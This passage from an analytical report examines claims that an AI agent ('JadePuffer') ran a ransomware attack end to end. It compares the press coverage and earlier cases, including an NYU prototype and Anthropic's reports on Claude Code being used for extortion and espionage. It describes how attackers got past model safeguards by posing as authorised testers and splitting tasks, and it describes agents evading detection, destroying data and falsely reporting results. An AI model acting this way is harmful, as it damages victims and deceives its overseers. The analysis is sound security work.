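TechRadar followed on 8 July with *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026). TechRadar put Sysdig's phrase in quotation marks, but stated without them, later in the headline, that a language model ran the entire attack. Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* puts only "first" in quotation marks. Digital Trends hedged more than any of these in *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own*, which has "could be", "almost entirely" and "if confirmed" in its opening lines.

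The Decoder's headline names no source, but its article is one of the few to point out that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

The outlets also differed in what they said about people:

| Date | Source | Who makes the claim in the headline | What the article or headline says about people |
|---|---|---|---|
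| 3 July | The Next Web | "Researchers" | No human at the keyboard |
| 6 July | Muncaster | "Researchers" | A language model drove the whole campaign |
| 6 July | CyberScoop | Sysdig | A person chose the victim and set up the servers |
| 6 July | Constantin | Nobody on the page, Sysdig in the search title | No human directing the attack |
| 8 July | Cawley | "Experts" | A language model ran the attack entirely |
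| Undated | ITPro | "Cyber experts" | A person organised the attack |
| Undated | The Decoder | Nobody | No human seemed to be at the controls |

The phrase "no human at the keyboard" still allows for a human organiser. Clark himself used similar wording when he told CyberScoop that the model's decisions had driven the attack "rather than a human at the keyboard". The phrase "no human directing it" is harder to defend, because someone had chosen the victim.

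ITPro correctly reported that a person organised the attack, under a headline that said "there's a catch". But its subheading says the attack needed "a human in the loop", which usually means someone who checks or approves a system's actions while it works. The article instead describes a person who prepared the attack and then left the rest to the model.

The Next Web's first article came out too early to include Clark's clarification. Constantin's appeared on the evening of the day CyberScoop published the clarification, and Cawley's two days after that. But Clark's report had contained clues from the start, since it defines an agentic threat actor as an operator with an AI agent and considers whether the operator gave the agent a payment address.

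No outlet is known to have published a correction. By August, The Next Web had not added one to its first article. People who read only an early article would have had no reason to suspect that a person had picked the victim.

### Errors that go back to Sysdig's summary

Sysdig doesn't know where the database password came from. The Next Web reported this correctly on 3 July, as did Paganini (2026) in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*.

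Other accounts imply that the agent used stolen credentials to get from the first server to the second. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, published a draft for public comment, *JadePuffer* (2026). It says the attacker collected credentials on the Langflow server, "pivoted through weakly protected object storage" and destroyed the Nacos settings. The object storage was MinIO, and Clark reports no connection between anything the agent found there and the database. The draft cites Security Affairs, which had said that the password's origin was unknown.

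Constantin's summary gives a similar impression by going straight from credential theft to the database attack. The mistake also affected experts' advice. Shane Barney of Keeper Security told Alger that every entry point the agent exploited came from poor control of credentials, including secrets stored in the wrong place. That may be true of the database password, but nobody outside the operation knows whether it is.

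Clark probably encouraged this reading by writing in the conclusion that the agent "harvested and reused credentials", but the rest of the report doesn't show the agent using any credential it stole.

The coverage got Nacos wrong in the same way. The owner had changed the default signing key, and the agent got into Nacos through MySQL. But Clark's closing remarks say the attack "leaned on" a login bypass from 2021 and an unchanged default key. The Next Web reported that the agent had taken over Nacos with the old flaw and a key "no one had ever changed". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs made a similar mistake when he told Information Security Buzz that the bypass had provided the lateral movement.

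Ben Ronallo of Black Duck also cited the Nacos flaw in his comments to Alger. He argued that JadePuffer patiently worked through old flaws that companies had left unfixed because newer ones seemed more urgent. The Langflow flaw would have been a better example, since the agent did get in through it more than a year after the fix.

Other errors came from shortening Clark's text. He wrote that an operator no longer needs "deep expertise in any one step". Muncaster's list of takeaways describes the attack as achievable "without any operator expertise", which leaves out whatever skill it takes to set up the agent and its servers. ITPro says that Sysdig called JadePuffer the first agentic threat actor, but Clark's claim to a first was about ransomware, and he had already called another intruder an agentic threat actor in May.

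ZeroFox found a more serious distortion in some other reports, which say that specific, established ransomware groups have been confirmed to use AI agents. ZeroFox traced this claim to marketing material, says that primary sources don't support it, and advises its clients to disregard it.

### How much does the speed matter?

Several experts saw the 31-second repair of the Nacos login as the main lesson. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, told ITPro that when a first attempt fails, a person will wait, reconsider and consult others, while an agent tries again in under a minute. He concluded that defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage.

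The first part describes the login episode fairly, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The agent took 31 seconds to repair one failed step, and it still had other work to do before it could destroy anything. It spent about eight minutes just looking for a way out of the container, and Sysdig's Morin said the extortion stage took about half an hour.

Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, which helps organisations recover from breaches, made a more careful version of the argument to Muncaster and Alger. He said that if an agent can do in minutes what used to take an experienced attacker several hours, defenders have less time to detect the attack, contain it and recover. His version fits the published timings better, although nobody has measured how long a skilled person would have needed for the same attack.

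Barney compared the agent's speed with that of defenders, citing Keeper's own research, in which 72% of organisations could not detect credential misuse as it happened and most took hours to notice unauthorised use of powerful accounts. If those figures are right, many companies would also have missed a half-hour attack by a person, so the agent's speed matters most to the minority who can respond within minutes.

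Noelle Murata of Xcape went further than any of them and told Information Security Buzz that the operation made incident response that depends on people "completely obsolete". One attack on a database that accepted administrator logins from the open internet can't show that. Nobody has said whether anyone was monitoring the victim's server, so the case doesn't show how well a human response team would have done. Murata also said that basic security measures remain an effective barrier.

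Jim Sherlock of ProCircular thought cost mattered more than speed. He told the same outlet that a forgotten server might never have been worth a human attacker's time, but could be worth attacking if an agent can do it for pennies. His argument would hold even for a slow agent, if it was cheap and needed little supervision. Clark's report makes much the same point, that agents make it almost free to try every old flaw on every exposed machine.

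### An unskilled operator and a gradual change

Aaron Walton, the Expel analyst who thought the operator looked like an amateur, was more concerned about the coverage than the attack. He told Scholes that Sysdig had named the operator JadePuffer, but that others were using the name for the agent. This could lead people to blame the AI for a crime somebody had committed with it, and to fear attacks in which the AI chooses the targets. He stressed that the people who direct these agents can be held accountable.

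The articles support his complaint about the name. Alger writes that the researchers gave the name to "the LLM operator", while the summary in the OECD's incident database calls JadePuffer ransomware. But Sysdig's report caused some of the confusion. Clark defines JadePuffer as an operator, then attributes individual payloads and decisions to it, and his conclusion attributes everything to "an autonomous agent".

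Krell's comments show what Walton was worried about. Four days after CyberScoop reported that a person had set up the attack, Information Security Buzz quoted Krell as saying that the attack had run "without a human operator at any stage". He also explained that any attacker can use Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to list exposed servers in seconds. In that example, an attacker still decides what to search for.

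The security company Truesec doubted that the agent had acted autonomously. It said there was too little information to tell an agent working alone from a person who used an AI tool and judged each result before giving the next instruction. This objection is still sound, because nothing Sysdig has published, including its account of the planted text, rules out that a person approved each step.

Truesec also called the use of AI "more of an evolution than a revolution". Ransomware groups that specialise in small victims were running scripted attacks long before AI was widely used, because small networks are easier to attack automatically. Such groups can make money even if many attacks fail, as long as they attack enough victims. An unreliable agent might still be useful to them, though it would have to return data often enough for some victims to think it worth paying.

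Renfrow agreed that the change was gradual. He said that malware had been retrying failed actions and adapting to its surroundings for years, and that the new element was a language model making the decisions. He therefore thought Sysdig's claim of a "first documented case" needed more scrutiny. Whether the claim is correct depends on what counts as agentic ransomware.

Clark has not published a direct reply to Truesec, Walton or Renfrow, but his statements to CyberScoop address some of their points. He acknowledged that attackers had used scripts for years and that AI had already sped up individual steps, but said this attack was different because a model's own decisions drove it throughout. He rejected the suggestion that someone was steering the agent by pointing to its speed, which he said "no human matches". That is a weak answer to Truesec's version, in which the AI writes the code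 and the person only checks it.

Clark had already written in his report that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated, and an agent can carry out a crude attack by itself. So Truesec's remarks about the old flaw and the badly handled key don't contradict him.

ZeroFox took a middle position. It thought the case had "almost certainly" crossed a threshold, but that the code such agents write was still unreliable and likely to result in broken extortion demands. It cited JadePuffer's lost key and Sicarii, a ransomware program that reportedly had an AI-introduced encryption bug that made recovery impossible even with a working decryption program.

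ZeroFox therefore expected large groups such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit to test agents privately while less experienced criminals made their mistakes in public. The large groups depend on victims believing that payment will get their data back, so they have more to lose from an agent that destroys the key. If ZeroFox is right, the cases that researchers find will make criminal agents look less capable than they are. The reasoning is plausible but hard to check, because researchers wouldn't see the private tests.

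Krell expected complete kits for agent-run attacks, aimed at buyers with no technical ability, to be on sale within a year. ZeroFox had seen no such kits and criticised a "wave of vendor commentary" that presented them as imminent. But it expected the gap between what agents can do and what criminals can buy to close.

### What the experts' companies sell

Like Sysdig, other companies had something to gain from the story, and much of the expert comment came from people whose advice matched their employers' products. Barney recommended keeping secrets in a dedicated vault and limiting access to powerful accounts, and Keeper sells tools for both. Renfrow said the biggest implication might be for an organisation's ability to recover, and Fenix24's business is helping organisations do that. Ronallo said companies need to be able to see what they have to patch, and Black Duck sells software that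 finds known flaws.

The experts' commercial interests don't make their advice wrong. Sally Vincent of Exabeam, which sells security monitoring, told ITPro that the main reminder was to patch known flaws, and nearly everyone else recommended that too. Those interests show more in whether each expert called the central problem a failure of credential management, patching or recovery.

The sceptics also have services to sell. Expel monitors customers' systems for attacks and Truesec investigates breaches, so both benefit from a reputation for staying calm. Scholes' article, with "we aren't panicking (yet)" in its title, appeared on Expel's website. ZeroFox sells intelligence from criminal forums, and its warning about other vendors' exaggerations also advertises its access to those forums. It acknowledges that it can't always independently verify what it learns there.

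Readers can assess Truesec's doubt about the agent more easily than ZeroFox's forecast, because the doubt relies only on evidence Sysdig published. The experts who emphasised speed had the same evidence, and none of those quoted said they had examined the captured payloads themselves.

### What institutions recorded

The OECD's database lists the case under the title "First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack Targets Databases". It classifies the attack as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened. An AI system generated both the summary and the explanation of the classification, and the explanation refers to what "the article" describes. The entry is therefore a program's classification of a news story, not the result of an OECD investigation.

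The Cloud Security Alliance nevertheless lists the OECD entry among the sources it says "corroborated" Sysdig's disclosure. The others are Bleeping Computer, Security Affairs, The Register and The Hacker News. Paganini's article for Security Affairs summarizes Clark's report and quotes it at length, but adds no new evidence. The draft is more careful about the agent's independence. It says the agent worked without human supervision "at the tactical level", so a person may still have set the goal.

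ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency response team, published *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) on 6 July. The notice calls the case "potentially the first" of its kind and cites Bleeping Computer as its source, so it is at least two steps removed from the evidence. It also says the agent could adapt to errors within about 31 seconds, which generalises from the time of a single repair. Its advice to update Langflow, restrict external access and review stored credentials doesn't depend on that figure.

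SANS, which trains security professionals, discussed Clark's report in its August livestream on ransomware. *Stay Ahead of Ransomware August 2026* (DeGrazia, 2026) repeats the claim that no human was at the keyboard and lists thorough comments, emoji, uniform formatting and fast responses as signs that an attacker is an AI. Clark's report mentions the comments and the speed but not emoji.

Her guest Sean O'Connor, who wrote a SANS course on investigating cybercrime, compared this to the older practice of identifying authors by their writing style. If a company was already finding and closing its exposed systems, he said of JadePuffer, "whether it's agentic or not is irrelevant".

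## Was JadePuffer the first AI-run ransomware attack?

Sysdig was the third company in less than a year to announce a first of this kind. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) reported the first known AI-powered ransomware. That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described what Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without people. Clark presented "first documented case" as his team's assessment, and the notes to the podcast he joined in August 2026 describe it only as "one of the first".

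The three claims don't necessarily conflict, because they are about different things. For JadePuffer to be the first AI-run ransomware attack, no earlier case can meet all of these conditions:

- The attack hit a real organisation.
- The attacker demanded payment for data that the attack had made unusable. Stealing data and threatening to publish it is extortion, but it isn't ransomware in the usual sense.
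- A language model chose the steps.
- AI carried out every technical stage, from the break-in to the ransom note.
- Someone published an account of the attack.

Each attack discussed here had a human organiser, so that doesn't disqualify any of them. The condition about choosing steps is needed because automated attacks aren't new. The groups that van Liebergen and colleagues studied were already wiping MySQL databases and leaving ransom notes on a large scale.

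### A laboratory prototype that looked like malware

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a ransomware program they built at New York University that uses a language model to write its attack code while it runs. The program contains instructions in ordinary English, sends them to the model one task at a time, and runs the code it receives.

The attack has four phases. In "reconnaissance", the model writes code to identify the machine and list the user's files. In "leverage", it picks out the files that look sensitive and tries to read them. In "launch", it decides whether to encrypt, copy out or destroy the files, and writes code to do so. In "notify", it writes a ransom note tailored to the victim.

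After a coding task, the program sends the output back to the model, which judges whether the code worked. If it didn't, the model's comments go into the next attempt. JadePuffer's agent seems to have corrected its mistakes in a similar loop.

Raz and colleagues tested two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The targets were a Windows computer, a company server and a Raspberry Pi that stood in for an industrial controller. For each target, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and hid ten sensitive files in each set.

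| Measure | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Files found by the scan | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which the program read the sensitive files, by type of target | 90% to 100% | 10% to 40% |
| Selected files successfully encrypted, copied or destroyed | 90% | 96% |
| Correct encryption code, among runs where it worked at all | 1 of 8 | All |

The larger model did badly at reading sensitive files because it often refused to write the code. This rarely mattered much, since the attack could continue without the files' contents and the only effect was a less personal ransom note. Both models were much worse at recognising sensitive files on the controller, where they found fewer than half. Many of those files were settings the machine needed to run, and their names were less revealing than a name like "passwords".

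A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Raz and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices, or nothing beyond the hardware with a downloaded model.

The prototype was better ransomware than JadePuffer's June code in that it preserved each key for the attacker, as ENCFORGE did. But most of the smaller model's encryption code contained small errors. Raz and colleagues thought an attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to match, though in rare cases the data might be lost for good.

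The prototype doesn't meet the first condition, because the researchers attacked only their own machines. The model also had fewer decisions to make than "LLM-orchestrated" suggests. The researchers had set the order of the phases, written the instructions for each task, limited the model to three kinds of attack and given it an outline of the encryption code. JadePuffer's agent appears to have had more freedom, although its operator's instructions could have contained a similar plan.

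The prototype didn't cover every stage either. Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker was already on the machine, and left out negotiation, payment and spreading to other machines.

"PromptLock", which ESET found on VirusTotal, was almost certainly this prototype. VirusTotal is a Google site where people upload suspicious files for security companies' software to check. The university team had uploaded the prototype there, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The samples ESET found used GPT-OSS-20B to write scripts in Lua, an unusual choice of programming language that Raz and colleagues had also made.

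ESET had said from the start that it hadn't seen PromptLock in a real attack and thought it was a demonstration or unfinished work. On 3 September 2025, it added a note that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* calls PromptLock the university's own prototype.

ESET still says the samples are the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is reasonable if "ransomware" means a program, but an attack also needs a victim. The mix-up was possible because ESET had only files to examine. Sysdig recorded an attacker at work, so it is less likely to have made the same mistake.

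### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used AI to extort real organisations almost a year before JadePuffer. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations that the operation may have affected within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

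The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions containing preferred attack methods, a way of ranking targets, and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude searched for weak remote-access systems, collected passwords, moved through victims' networks and copied out data. It also disguised attack programs as Microsoft software when security tools detected them.

Claude played a larger role in the extortion than anything Sysdig reported for JadePuffer. It analysed victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote notes that quoted their own figures. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in it. Anthropic says in one place that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but elsewhere that some exceeded $500,000.

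In the earlier case, the attacker threatened to publish the stolen data but didn't encrypt anything. This may have been a business decision, since Anthropic's simulated example of Claude's report on one break-in lists encrypting the victim's whole network as a possible next step. JadePuffer therefore wasn't the first extortion operation in which an AI agent did much of the technical work, but the earlier one wasn't ransomware in the strict sense.

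It is harder to say how far Claude was in charge. Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" and directing the operation. Clark used Klein's expression about JadePuffer.

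Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude worked on every stage while a person directed it. But Anthropic changed its emphasis when it had a newer case to present as more autonomous. It never published Claude's percentage share of the August operation or a list of the operator's decisions.

In another case from the August report, a criminal sold ransomware that AI had helped to write. Unlike JadePuffer, this doesn't count as an AI-run attack, because using AI to write ransomware is different from having an agent carry out the attack.

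### Espionage with a few human decisions

Anthropic gave much more detail about human decisions in its November report on a campaign it had detected in mid-September 2025. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

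People chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value.

The system stopped at important points, where a person had to approve the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter account, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

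Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work but didn't explain how it measured this. The percentage doesn't seem to be a simple share of time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people contributed only 4% to 5% of the time. The estimate may also include the work of choosing targets and preparing the system.

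Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. JadePuffer's agent made similarly doubtful claims about its backup and encryption, but there is no sign that anyone checked them before the victim's data was gone.

The espionage campaign wasn't ransomware, because nobody demanded a ransom. But an AI agent mostly carried it out, so JadePuffer wasn't the first cyberattack of that kind.

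### The objections to Anthropic and to Sysdig

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, and most often complained that they couldn't check it. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own networks). Kevin Beaumont made this point in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A researcher known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, added that Anthropic hadn't named the attackers' tools or explained how a defender could recognise an AI agent.

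Anthropic said it had shared information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, but this gave outsiders nothing to test. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, repeats the figure of about 30 targets and names the campaign after the company that reported it.

This objection hardly applies to Sysdig, which published the attacker's internet address, extracts from its code and the times of some of its actions. But Sysdig knows less than Anthropic did about the most important question here, how much people directed the attack. Anthropic ran the model, so it could see what people asked Claude to do and when they stepped in. Similar records for JadePuffer could settle Truesec's doubt about whether a person was steering its agent, but nobody has published any.

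Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the attack looked like a "hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions. She found the 90% figure hard to accept because people had to correct Claude's errors. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought Anthropic's account was plausible in many details but probably overstated.

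Mitrokotsa's description is close to Anthropic's, which includes the approvals and the errors. She mainly disagrees about how much credit the AI deserves for the work between approvals. The argument over JadePuffer is similar, except that Sysdig's first report left out the person who organised the attack, while Anthropic's November report discussed the human role from the start.

Dan Tentler of Phobos Group had a different reason for doubt. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". The university prototype is some evidence against him. To get past the models' safeguards, Raz and colleagues only worded each task like a legitimate request and never showed the model the whole plan, which is roughly what Anthropic says the spies did. But the larger model still refused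 often enough to spoil one part of the attack, so Tentler's experience of uncooperative models is believable.

Some researchers also argued that agents couldn't yet complete tasks with many steps without human help, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. That objection was stronger in November 2025 than it is now, after another year of progress in AI agents.

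Critics also suspected commercial motives. Security professional Daniel Card called Anthropic's announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had its own interest in that argument. Sysdig has a commercial interest too.

Anthropic did correct one error the day after publication. It had written on its web page that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and it changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The error made the attack sound far faster than it was, and Anthropic had used speed as part of its argument that no person could have been doing the work.

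### Cases from the first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most serious rivals from around the time of JadePuffer for the title of first AI-run ransomware attack. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time the company included indicators of compromise for several of them.

One set of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers and, in about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens. Anthropic writes that AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

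In a separate break-in at a technology provider, ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data and put it on a public website to press the victim for a ransom. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work the AI did in that attack. It also doesn't date either break-in, so either could have happened before or after late June.

These affiliates may well have used agents for extortion before JadePuffer did. But Anthropic describes theft and threats to publish the stolen data, and does not mention encrypted or deleted data. People also controlled choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

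Another criminal in the September report, a Russian speaker, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. The criminal also ran agents that tested websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision. Anthropic doesn't say that agents carried out this theft, and it again reports no encryption.

In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents against 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist sabotaged one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. The hacktivist wanted to expose people in a political movement, and Anthropic reports no ransom demand.

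None of these accounts shows that an AI agent ran a ransomware attack before JadePuffer. An earlier case could have gone unrecognized, because a victim who finds an encrypted server and a ransom note may not be able to tell that an agent was responsible. The attack that Sysdig recorded may also have had a predecessor, since Microsoft dates the same attacker's deletion of Azure storage accounts to early June, a few weeks earlier.

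### What JadePuffer did first

| Case | Real victim | Ransom demand | Data made unusable | Who chose the steps | Technical stages done by AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware 3.0, also known as PromptLock (August 2025) | No | Test notes only | On test machines | The model, within a fixed plan | From survey to note, without a break-in | Design, test results and sample fingerprints |
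| Extortion with Claude Code (reported August 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Claude, under a person's direction | Work on most stages, without encryption | Description and simulated examples |
| Espionage with Claude Code (September 2025) | Yes | No | No | Claude, with human approval at important points | Most work from survey to theft | Description |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (December 2025 to August 2026) | Yes | Yes | None reported | Agents, with people choosing targets | Nearly all of one break-in | Description and some indicators |
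| JadePuffer (late June 2026) | Yes, according to Sysdig | Yes | Yes | Probably the agent | From break-in to note, using a database password of unknown origin | Code extracts, timings and internet addresses |

JadePuffer is the only case here that combines a real victim, a ransom demand and data that the attack made unusable. The claim that AI handled every stage is its weakest point. The agent broke into the Langflow server by itself, but that machine was probably Sysdig's decoy. The agent entered the real victim's database with a password it already had, so nobody has shown that it broke into the organisation that lost its data by itself.

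Clark's claim therefore holds only without "end-to-end". Among the publicly documented cases known so far, JadePuffer is the first in which an AI agent made a real organisation's data unusable and left a ransom note. Even this narrower claim depends on Sysdig's word that the database belonged to a real third party.

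## What does the case show about the cost, skill and spread of AI-run crime?

In July, Clark told CyberScoop that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had dropped "to whatever it costs to run an agent". He expected more attacks because this one had been so cheap. In full, Sysdig's argument is:

- An agent supplies the technical skill that its operator lacks.
- Running the agent costs little, and almost nothing on a stolen AI account.
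- At that price, an operator can try every old flaw on every exposed machine.
- Attacks will therefore multiply.

The June attack is fair evidence about the skill and cost involved in AI-run crime, but much weaker evidence that such attacks will multiply, because nobody has shown that the operator earned anything.

### How much skill did the agent replace?

According to ZeroFox, most affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers, are competent at one or two stages of an attack and rely on playbooks or colleagues for the rest. ZeroFox thinks this lack of skill has probably been the main limit on the number of ransomware attacks for years, and that an AI agent removes it.

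The agent recognised MinIO, for example, and could query it, although Clark said on the August podcast that he hadn't been very familiar with the service himself. He said attackers used to have to stop and read up on whatever they found, while a model already has the knowledge. He had seen other agents work through five or six layers of a network.

But an operator still has to set up the agent, supply its servers and keep the model from refusing, and in June somebody probably also gave it a password. Nobody knows how skilled JadePuffer's operator was, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. Morin exaggerated on the podcast when she said that now "all you need is an LLM". Ransomware also has to make money, and the agent was worst at this part, since it kept no decryption key to sell and may have invented the payment address.

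ARTEX is an open-source program in which a language model carries out penetration tests, the authorised break-ins that organisations use to check their defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July 2026. A November FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), warns that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. Some of these attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

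As of August, ZeroFox had seen no ready-made kits for sale, and it said the appearance of one would be a sign that agent-run attacks were about to spread. ARTEX was already available for free on GitHub by then. The FBI describes it as automating the work from reconnaissance to data theft, so it isn't a ransomware kit, but it covers the stages that ZeroFox thought most affiliates struggled with. The developer took it down in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

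Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that these tools give the typical attacker no new capability. This assessment is more modest than the FBI's warning but compatible with it, because a tool that gives an expert no new knowledge can still greatly help a novice. According to the NCSC, agents offer experts speed, thoroughness and low cost.

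### What would several hundred steps cost?

AI companies charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. Most of an agent's bill is usually for reading, because the model receives much of the session again at every step. Sysdig hasn't published JadePuffer's token counts or named its model, so any estimate depends on assumptions. These seem reasonable:

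- 700 steps, the middle of Clark's range of 600 to 800 payloads
- an average of 50,000 tokens read at each step, covering the instructions, earlier code and earlier results
- 1,000 tokens written at each step, enough for a script of two or three thousand characters and a little planning

The model would then read 35 million tokens and write 700,000. The middle price in the table below is what Anthropic charged for its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025. The others are a tenth of that price and five times it, and readers can scale the results to newer prices. Many providers heavily discount text the model has already processed in the same session, so the last column assumes 90% off everything the model reads.

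| Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost of the session | Cost with the reading discount |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 / $1.50 | $12 | $2 |
| $3 / $15 | $116 | $21 |
| $15 / $75 | $578 | $105 |

A session like the one in June therefore probably cost between a few dollars and a few hundred, not counting failed sessions, servers and the operator's time. The New York University prototype's $0.70 was for a far shorter run.

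An attacker who runs an agent on a stolen account leaves the account's owner with the bill. According to ZeroFox, thieves collect keys from badly configured cloud systems and exposed AI tools and resell them cheaply. JadePuffer's agent was looking for such keys, but nobody has shown that it ran on one. By this estimate, using a stolen key would have saved the operator perhaps a hundred dollars. Having the account in someone else's name may be a bigger attraction than the savings.

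So Clark is right that the attack was cheap, at least compared with hiring a skilled intruder. Whether such an attack is profitable depends on the ransom. Most of the database extortion payments that van Liebergen and colleagues traced were for $1,000 or less. If victims who pay send $500 each, an operator who spends $116 on every victim needs almost one in four to pay just to cover the cost of the model. An agent is therefore a poor replacement for a fixed script that wipes a database and leaves a note, which costs almost nothing per victim.

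Ransoms from larger victims could more easily cover the cost of running an agent. ZeroFox cites FunkSec, a group that used AI to help write its ransomware and asked for about $10,000 on average, which is low for ransomware. One such payment would cover 86 sessions at the middle price. Agents therefore make most sense against organisations that can pay thousands of dollars but that a skilled intruder wouldn't have bothered to attack. For an agent to attack a forgotten server for pennies, as Jim Sherlock suggests it could, the session would have to be far shorter or the model far cheaper.

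### Cheap destruction and unproven profit

Attackers could already use scripts to try old flaws on every exposed machine. Decoy Langflow servers run by TrendAI and VulnCheck had recorded thousands of attempts, and scripts can account for most of them. An agent makes more difference after the break-in, when the intruder has to work out what an unfamiliar machine connects to.

AI agents may also make minor weaknesses more dangerous. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that AI-run attacks quickly combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator access. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) The NCSC similarly says that an agent can find forgotten keys in minutes, when they might once have gone unnoticed for years. If this is right, more machines become worth attacking even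 though the flaws are old.

Cheap attacks will lead to more attacks only if people have a reason to carry them out. For most ransomware operators that reason is money, and the June attack is poor evidence that agents can earn it, because the operator had no dependable way to return the data.

The attack is, however, strong evidence that destroying data is cheap. The victim's loss didn't depend on whether the operator could collect a ransom. Someone who wants to hurt a competitor or a political opponent has no use for the decryption key and could get the same result for about the same price. An inexperienced criminal can do as much damage by accident, before learning that the extortion doesn't make money.

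ZeroFox judges that traditional ransomware still earns more per successful break-in, so it expects agents to bring in new operators rather than replace existing ones. In its experience, a new criminal method starts with one operator, attracts one to three imitators, and becomes common among affiliates after 12 to 18 months. The closest comparison it gives is double extortion, in which attackers both encrypt data and threaten to publish it. The Maze group pioneered this in late 2019, and by the end of 2020 at least 15 ransomware families had used it in about 1,200 incidents.

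The comparison with double extortion may overstate how fast agents will spread. Double extortion spread because it gave victims with good backups a new reason to pay. JadePuffer's first attack gave nobody a reason to pay, and ENCFORGE only brought the operator up to the standard of other ransomware. If agents spread as fast as double extortion, it will be because they save labour.

Data theft may suit these attackers better than ransomware, because a thief can sell stolen data without giving anything back, so a lost decryption key doesn't matter. The FBI's November alert describes ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, carried out for money, in which the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

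### The 3AM attack, part human and part agent

An attack on a group of British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group is a better test of the forecast. Baciu published Bitdefender's investigation of the attack on 3 November 2026. Researchers first saw the group's encryption program in February 2023, so 3AM was not new (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*).

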